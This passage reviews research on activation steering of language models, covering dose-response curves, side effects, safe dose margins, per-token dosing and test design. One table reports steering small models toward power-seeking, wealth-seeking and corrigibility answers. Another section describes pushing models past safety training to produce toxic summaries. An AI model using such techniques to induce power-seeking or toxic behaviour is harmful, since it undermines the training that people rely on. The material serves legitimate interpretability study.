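Steering produced slightly more of the requested behaviour than prompting did, but it lowered accuracy by an average of 20 points in the small model and 14 in the large one. The effect varied widely between behaviours. Steering the 8B model to be concise left accuracy at 61%, while steering it to be educational cut accuracy to 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options.

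Some of these losses reflect incoherent output rather than lost knowledge. Sprejer and colleagues counted a reply as wrong if it never gave an answer in the required form, even if the model could have answered correctly. Such replies were mostly incoherent. Replies with the lowest coherence scores were right only 30% to 35% of the time, compared with 70% to 90% for the most coherent. The study tested only the strength that Auto Steer chose for each description, so it gives one point on each dose-response curve.

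The behaviour scores clustered at 1 and 5, but they pool 14 behaviours and 171 questions that surely differ in their thresholds, so the clustering may not indicate two states.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways of controlling Gemma-2 models, including prompting and fine-tuning, on 500 concepts. Its side-effect score averages eleven measures, including fluency, mathematics, social bias and truthfulness, each expressed as a loss relative to its full range. For methods with an adjustable strength, side effects generally grew with the wanted effect. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a written prompt without also having worse side effects. This held in over 99% of a million random reweightings of the eleven measures, and in about 90% when a few measures carried most of the weight.

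The same dose can do different amounts of damage on different inputs. Yang and colleagues built their vectors from English examples, chose one dose per method, and then repeated the test in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. These are results for Gemma-2 2B, on scales from 0 to 2:

| Method | Gain in concept: English / other | Loss of relevance: English / other | Loss of fluency: English / other |
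|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Trained vector, strength set per token, all layers | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Difference of means, one layer | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

With the difference of means, the concept was expressed as well in the other languages as in English, but the damage more than doubled. Testing the dose only in English would not have revealed this. The method may work better at a different layer, because the researchers applied it at layer 20 of 26, well past where Raj found the largest effects in most models.

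### The margin between working and harmful doses

Pharmacologists face the same problem with drugs and summarise it with the therapeutic index, the dose that is toxic to half of the subjects divided by the dose that works in half of them. The equivalent for steering is

margin = smallest dose that does a stated harm / smallest dose that has a stated effect

If the margin is above 1, some doses produce the effect without the harm; if it is below 1, none do. The units of α cancel, so margins are comparable across studies even when one study used raw coefficients and the other used relative doses. The margin still depends on what counts as an effect and what counts as a harm.

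Few studies report both doses. Three that do give very different margins:

| Target and model | Dose that works | Dose that harms | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower, Llama 3.1 8B (Louapre) | 0.33, concept appears | 0.67, collapse | About 2 |
| Calm text, GPT-2 (Jeong) | At most 0.02, anger gives way | Above 0.05, incoherence | More than 2.5 |
| Toxic summaries, Llama 3 8B (Braun and colleagues) | Between 1.5 and 2, toxicity appears | Between 1 and 1.5, quality falls | Between 0.5 and 1 |

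The ranges for the summaries reflect the doses tested, which rose from 1 to 1.5, 2 and 5. Toxicity first appeared at a dose of 2, when the summaries had already deteriorated, and the model often repeated toxic words instead of writing a toxic summary. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which makes the model avoid toxic text until the steering is very strong. Training has lowered the starting log-odds of toxic text and raised the dose needed to produce it, while the dose that degrades the summaries has stayed the same or fallen.

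Sentiment was easier to steer without harming the summaries. Summary quality remained stable up to a dose of about 1.5, and in Llama 1B a dose of 1 already changed sentiment about as much as a prompt asking for an optimistic summary. This suggests that the dose at which quality declines is at least 1.5 times the effective dose, although the two figures come from different models.

These numbers are smaller under a stricter definition of harm. If any visible drop in text quality counts as harm, the margin for the Eiffel Tower is close to 1.

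A margin based on typical prompts can also be too optimistic. Suppose the chance of the wanted effect follows the logistic curve from the earlier example, with its midpoint at a dose of 7, and the chance of collapse follows an equally steep curve with its midpoint at 14. The therapeutic index is 2. But getting the effect 99% of the time requires a dose of 11.6, and keeping collapse below 1% requires a dose under 9.4. The margin for these stricter requirements is 0.8, so no dose meets both.

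### The bird question and model size

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a blog post, plots a wanted effect and a harm against dose on the same graph. The aim was to make Gemma 3 models answer "owl" when asked "What type of bird is a caracara?", though a caracara is a falcon. The vector was the activation at the word "owl" minus the activation at "hawk" in otherwise identical sentences. For each dose, the graph shows the share of answers that contain "owl" and the loss on five simple Python problems. The usable window is the range of doses at which the model says "owl" but can still program.

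The window narrowed as the models grew and disappeared in the largest ones, which became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The three smaller models showed the same trend on two other questions, about a capital city and a planet, although the planet question was the easiest to steer.

Braun and colleagues found that larger models followed the steering more closely and kept their summaries coherent at doses that ruined smaller models' summaries. Sprejer and colleagues likewise found that steering reduced accuracy less in the 70B model than in the 8B model.

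The difference between the targets could reconcile these results. Making a summary cheerful or gloomy doesn't require overriding a fact the model has learned, but making the model call a caracara an owl does. A larger model probably starts with much lower log-odds for the wrong bird, so it would need a higher dose to give that answer. If the harmful dose rises more slowly with model size, the range of doses that work without harm eventually disappears. The blogger offers a related explanation, that larger models recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy, which would make one vector at one layer less effective.

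The sweep used only five programming problems and one vector per question, though. If each problem is scored pass or fail, the score can only fall in steps of 20 points. The owl vector also steered away from "hawk", although the answer it had to displace was "falcon". A commenter who used a different method, which trains an edit to the model's weights, saw no clear limit in Gemma 3 models up to 12 billion parameters. The result is a reason to measure the margin again for each model size, but it doesn't establish that steering generally fails in large models.

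### Whether side effects start at a common dose

Most of the measurements suggest that side effects start at lower doses than the wanted behaviour and build up gradually. One might expect the two to begin together if steering set off a sudden, network-wide change at a threshold dose.

The toxic summaries are the clearest case, because their quality fell at a lower dose than the one that produced toxicity. As the dose rose, the models first invented facts that suited the target, such as happy events that were not in the article, and only later began to repeat words. Sentiment vectors caused more of these inventions than readability vectors did.

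Yang and colleagues also found effects at the low end of the range. Some weak doses raised Gemma-2 2B's score on MMLU, and reversing the vector erased the gain or turned it into a loss. A purely quadratic cost would be the same in both directions, so the response must include a part proportional to α. This shows that steering affected the exam answers at doses too low to do much general damage.

Other results look more like a threshold, though a loss that grows with the square of the dose would look much the same in a noisy test. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites work by Soo and colleagues in which steering scales below 50 changed behaviour while preserving capabilities, and larger scales reduced capabilities progressively more. If the loss is quadratic and a dose lowers accuracy by 8 points, half the dose lowers it by 2 points and a quarter lowers it by half a point. Sampling error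 is typically 3 or 4 points on a 171-question exam like Sprejer and colleagues', so the first detectable loss would come near the full dose.

Collapse into gibberish is the side effect most likely to appear at the same dose on every test, because gibberish fails all of them. But the dose at which collapse starts varies between prompts, as it did between Louapre's two questions.

Plotting each side effect against dose on logarithmic axes would help distinguish these possibilities. A quadratic loss gives a straight line with a slope of 2, and an off-target shift in log-odds gives a slope of 1. A threshold would appear as a much steeper stretch, at the same dose for every measure if the threshold is shared. The test requires continuous measures, such as cross-entropy and logit differences.

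## Choosing a dose that controls behaviour reliably

A margin between working and harmful doses is useful only if a single dose falls inside it for nearly every prompt. Onset and collapse doses both vary between prompts, and an average response may not show how many prompts a fixed dose fails on.

### One dose for many prompts

Suppose onset doses follow a normal distribution with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, and each prompt goes from no effect to full effect very close to its own onset. At a dose of 6, the average response is 50%, but half the prompts show the full effect and the other half have hardly changed. Very few show a mild effect, so this dose would not work for an operator who wanted one on every prompt.

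A higher dose reaches more prompts but also makes more of them collapse. If collapse doses have a mean of 12 and the same spread, and are independent of the onset doses, the results are:

| Fixed dose | Prompts past onset | Prompts not yet collapsed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 8 | 84% | 98% | 82% |
| 9 | 93% | 93% | 87% |
| 10 | 98% | 84% | 82% |
| 12 | 99.9% | 50% | 50% |

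The best fixed dose fails on 13% of prompts. Setting the dose separately for each prompt would reduce failures to the 2% of prompts whose collapse dose is below their onset dose.

If steering shifts a behaviour's log-odds linearly with dose, the dose at which the behaviour appears can vary between prompts because they differ in starting log-odds (L₀) or slope (k). The behaviour reaches a probability of 50% at a dose of −L₀/k. When L₀ is −4, that dose is 2 for a slope of 2 and 8 for a slope of 0.5. With the same L₀ and a negative slope, no positive dose reaches 50%.

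In 2024, Tan and colleagues measured such slopes for individual questions in 40 multiple-choice datasets, using Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, and found that they varied widely. In datasets where steering worked well overall, the distribution of slopes had a single peak. Where the typical slope was low, the slopes often formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero. In several datasets, the vector pushed the model's answers the wrong way on almost half of the questions, and a larger dose would push them further.

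The answer format explained much of the variation in some datasets and little in others. In one dataset, a vector might work better when the trait-showing answer was "A", and in another when it was "B", even though the training examples were balanced. The clusters are differences in slope between questions, not two states at one dose, so they are not evidence of ignition.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* looks for signs of unreliable steering in the activations, using 36 similar datasets and Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired positive and negative activations pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations overlapped little along the steering vector. Bas and Novak found no such link between separation and reliability, but they scored written answers and worked with different behaviours.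 Operators can use these signs to identify behaviours that will be hard to steer, but not to find the dose that a particular prompt needs.

### A dose for each token or item

One remedy is to let a classifier set the dose while the model runs. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, call their version DSAS. For an added vector, the rule at each token is

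h ← h + g(h) · λv  g(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ·h + b)))

where λ is the full dose and g, which lies between 0 and 1, is the classifier's estimate of how likely the activation is to come from unwanted text. Each steered layer has its own classifier. To reduce toxic language, the researchers trained the classifiers on just 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. They used the average activation of each sentence, because it is often unclear which word makes a sentence toxic.

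They compared methods at the strength that gave the least toxicity without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering exam accuracy by more than 3%. These are the toxicity scores, in per cent, for a mean-difference vector:

| Model | No steering | Fixed dose | Dose set per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5 | 13.7 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 |

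DSAS does better because it spares harmless text, so λ can be larger within the same limits. It also partly corrects itself, because the later classifiers weaken the steering if an early layer has already moved a token away from the toxic region.

However, the classifier estimates whether a token needs steering, not how large a dose it takes to change the output, so two clearly toxic prompts with different onset doses both get a dose close to λ. In a demonstration that steered a model away from bananas, the fixed dose produced a remark about programming after "Once upon a time", while DSAS continued the story even at twice the strength. DSAS worked less well after a prompt about a monkey eating bananas, where it removed the bananas but wrote about the monkey living in a text file.

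*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) sets the target for each token without a classifier. It multiplies a global target by the absolute cosine between the activation and the steering direction. This avoids large rotations for tokens unrelated to the concept, but it would work poorly for introducing a concept into text that doesn't yet contain it.

The dose can also vary from item to item. In *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, Cho (2026) studied how strongly a weak word suggests that a stronger one is false. People readily take "some" to mean "not all" but rarely take "warm" to mean "not hot". Cho sorted 121 such word pairs into five grades and steered more strongly towards the "not all" kind of reading for pairs in the higher grades.

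In four models, a uniform push raised the share of such readings but erased the differences between pairs. The rank correlation with the unsteered preferences was between −0.02 and 0.05, compared with 0.27 to 0.39 for graded pushes. Some of that higher correlation comes from the doses themselves, since Cho assigned them by grade. Cho changed stored activations and measured which reading they were closest to, but did not pass them back through the model, so the effect on written answers is unknown.

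### Rotation and curved paths

Steering by rotation removes one source of uneven doses. *Angular Steering* recommends it because the right coefficient for an added vector depends heavily on how long the activations are at each layer. In the version that Aparin and Gaintseva tested, every token ends up with the same cosine γ to the steering vector and keeps its original length r:

h ← r · (γv + √(1 − γ²) · u)

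Here v has length 1, and u is the unit vector for the part of the activation at right angles to v.

Aparin and Gaintseva compared two ways of giving every token's activation the same cosine similarity, γ, with the steering vector v. One rotates the activation without changing its length, and the other adds as much of v as that token needs. Both methods point the activation in the same direction, but addition also lengthens it. If the activation starts at right angles to v, its length grows by 5% at γ = 0.3 and 40% at γ = 0.7. At high γ, rotation worsened perplexity and exam accuracy much more than addition did. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strongly rotated activation of fixed length has too little room left for other information.

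Keeping the length fixed didn't improve ordinary steering much either. Adding a fixed dose and then shrinking each activation back to its original length gave results very similar to those of plain addition. Setting the angle for each token makes the dose more even, but two prompts with different starting log-odds, such as −2 and −8, will still need different angles.

Another variant, SphericalSteer, rotates an activation only if it leans far enough towards the opposite of the wanted value, according to *Steering Geometry* (2026). The same paper describes ODESteer, in which the activation follows a curved path. At every point x, a function f(x) gives the direction and speed of travel, and the dose is the time spent travelling:

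dx/dt = f(x), for a time T = α

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, use a different kind of curve. They map activations into a space that includes products of their coordinates, take a straight steering step there and map the result back. The step is curved in the original space, and its length depends on where the activation started. They then restore the part of the activation that the mapping left out.

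The table shows results for two small models tested on multiple-choice questions. It gives the largest rise, in percentage points, in the probability of the answer that shows the trait. "Corrigibility" means willingness to accept correction.

| Behaviour | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Llama 3.2 1B, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
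| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |

Curved steering had the larger effect in seven of these eight comparisons. When the models wrote freely, straight steering did better in four of eight comparisons, worse in three and equally well in one. For rudeness in the Llama model, straight steering raised the judge's score by 85.7 points, compared with 26.1 for curved steering.

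These are the largest average effects, so they don't show whether curved steering is more consistent across prompts. Its varying step length could make it more consistent. Activations further from their positive counterparts got longer steps for self-awareness (a rank correlation of 0.54) but shorter ones for corrigibility (−0.42). Raval and colleagues suggest checking this correlation before choosing curved steering.

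### Searching within a quality budget

All of these methods still have an overall strength that someone must choose. Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose a search in two steps, which follows from their theorems on steering strength:

1. Find the largest dose α* before the model clearly degenerates. Signs of degeneration are that nearly all the probability falls on a few tokens, or that different prompts give the same output.
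2. Between 0 and α*, choose the dose at which the concept appears most often while the damage stays within a budget, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy.

They propose this procedure in their conclusion but report no test of it. In the example where the behaviour starts at log-odds of −7 and gains 1 per unit of dose, damage equals α² and collapse occurs at a dose of 14. A damage budget of 81 therefore allows doses up to 9, and at a dose of 9 the behaviour appears 88% of the time. In their solvable model, the target concept keeps becoming more likely as the dose rises, so the best dose is the largest one the budget allows. Measured curves often peak and then fall, so in practice one has to search the whole allowed range.

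The search also returns a single dose for all prompts, and average damage can stay within the limit even when the output on a few prompts has collapsed completely. A stricter version would also limit the damage on the worst 5% of prompts. Cross-entropy on ordinary text would miss many off-target effects, so those need separate limits.

### Steering when a model acts

A dose can make a model do something more often without making it better at judging when to do it. On When2Call, a test of when a model should call a software tool, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini are almost equally accurate (65% and 64%). But Gemma rarely calls the tool even when it should, while Phi usually calls it, including in many cases where it shouldn't.

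Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, use signal detection theory to separate a model's sensitivity, d′, from its criterion, c, which is higher when the model is more reluctant to act. They then use steering to try to lower c without changing d′.

To find a direction, they asked each model 1,880 questions about tools, such as whether a humidifier is a wise choice for a very dry room. They trained a linear classifier to predict the model's own "yes" or "no" from its activations 60% of the way through the network. The classifier's direction ŵ, scaled to length 1, became the steering vector:

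h ← h + λ · (r̄ / √d) · ŵ

Here r̄ is the model's average activation length at that layer and d is the number of dimensions, so the relative dose is λ/√d. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, λ = 16 gives a relative dose of 0.25.

For each of 16 models, researchers tried a range of steering strengths on 600 When2Call examples and kept the strengths that left sensitivity (d′) within 25% of its unsteered value. From these, they chose the strength with the lowest decision criterion.

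| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Significant shift towards acting, passed every control | 4 |
| Significant shift towards acting, failed at least one control | 7 |
| No significant shift | 4 |
| No strength kept d′ within 25% | 1 |

Eleven models shifted significantly while d′ stayed stable by this rule. To pass the controls, the shift had to be at least three times as large as the shift from any of three other directions of equal length. It also had to change steadily with dose and keep at least half its size after the researchers removed the directions for refusal, flattery and general engagement. The count of eleven may be generous because it includes Gemma 3 27B, whose fitted criterion moved very slightly the wrong way across the stable range.

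Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 was the only model with no usable dose. Every strength the researchers tried changed its sensitivity too much, so the usual advice to keep adjusting the dose would not have helped within that set of strengths.

Steering can make decisions worse even when d′ is stable. In Mistral-Small-24B, it raised the share of examples with a tool call from 37% to 55%, but accuracy fell by 3 points. The criterion went from 0.39 (too cautious) to −0.13 (slightly too eager). The steering strength was chosen to give the lowest criterion, but choosing the strength that brought the criterion closest to neutral might have worked better.

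The right dose also differed between tasks. Dong and colleagues steered five models towards acting on five benchmarks, and balanced accuracy, which weights the two kinds of example equally, fell in 12 of the 25 cases. It fell in only one case when they instead chose the sign and strength for each benchmark from 50 labelled examples. On benchmarks with a fixed answer token, adding a constant to that token's logit worked as well as steering in 19 of 20 cases. This fits the idea that steering mostly adds a constant to the log-odds, at least for decisions of this kind.

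### What a test should include

The doses in a test need to be closer together than the range over which a single prompt's response changes. In a related experiment on their tool questions, Dong and colleagues found only one nonzero strength in Gemma 3 12B that met their conditions. At λ = 2, the model said "yes" 47% of the time. At λ = 4, it said "yes" 81% of the time and the criterion was outside the measurable range. That rise is only 1.6 units of log-odds, so it doesn't require a sudden jump, but a grid that started at 4 would have missed the usable dose. A coarse sweep followed by closely spaced doses around onset and collapse would avoid this without fine spacing across the whole range.

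Random vectors of the same length as the steering vector are a necessary control, but sometimes a weak one. In Qwen3-8B, the steering vector changed the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits by 18.7 on average, while a random vector of the same length changed it by 1.2. Dong and colleagues therefore also scaled random vectors up until they disturbed the answers about as much as the steering vector did. Of eight such vectors in four models, four left the criterion roughly unchanged and four made the model give the same answer to everything. A test should include both comparisons, since the scaled-up vectors show whether any equally strong disturbance has the same effect.

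Along with the mean at the chosen dose, a tester should report how many prompts have passed onset, how many moved the wrong way and how many collapsed. Detecting rare failures requires large samples. If none of 300 randomly chosen prompts fails, the true failure rate is probably below 1%, but if none of 50 fails, it could still be nearly 6%.

The test should also cover several tasks, including some that the steering is not meant to affect. Mistral-Small-24B had a range of usable doses on When2Call but none on two of four further benchmarks. A dose that is safe for one task can therefore be unusable for another, even with the same model and vector.

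Finally, the outputs should be as long as those the model will produce in use. Aparin and Gaintseva generated 128 tokens per output, and a When2Call decision is even shorter. If a steered model had a 0.1% chance at each token of starting to repeat itself and never recovering, it would fail in 12% of 128-token replies and 86% of 2,000-token replies, so a collapse dose measured on short replies will be too high for long ones.

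### How much a small error in dose matters

How much a small dosing error matters depends on the shape of the dose-response curve. For example, a prompt might produce a behaviour 0.1% of the time without steering and 50% of the time at a dose of 7. If the response is logistic, the log-odds of the behaviour rise by 1 per unit of dose throughout. If the response has a plateau, the log-odds stay flat up to a dose of 5 and then rise by 3.5 per unit. If the response is an ignition, the prompt switches between two states at a dose of 7.

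| Dose | Logistic | Plateau | Ignition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 6.5 | 38% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 7 | 50% | 50% | Either state |
| 7.5 | 62% | 85% | Nearly 100% |
| 10 | 95% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

With a logistic curve, a small error in dose causes a moderate error in behaviour, and intermediate levels of the behaviour are possible. An operator could measure a prompt's starting log-odds, estimate the slope from a few doses and calculate the dose for a chosen probability. The drawback is that even small doses change the probability of the behaviour. A dose of 3 makes a rare behaviour about 20 times as common, which could be serious if the behaviour is harmful and the model answers millions of requests.

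When the response to steering starts with a plateau, small doses do no harm but also have no useful effect. The operator has to find where the plateau ends, because a slope measured at low doses would badly underestimate the effect of higher ones. Beyond that point, the response is so steep that an error of half a unit in the dose changes the probability by 35 percentage points. Aiming for an intermediate probability would be unreliable unless the operator could adjust the dose to where the plateau ends for each prompt.

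With ignition, no dose produces an intermediate level of the behaviour for a single prompt. The safest working dose would be well above the highest threshold among the prompts and below the lowest collapse dose, because small errors in dose have no effect in that range. To keep the behaviour off, the operator would need to stay well below the lowest threshold, since near it a slightly larger dose or a suggestive phrase in the prompt could trigger the full effect in many tasks at once. If the steered state also showed hysteresis, returning to the previous dose would not turn the behaviour off again. The operator would have to lower the dose much further, or stop steering and clear the text and cache that sustain the state.
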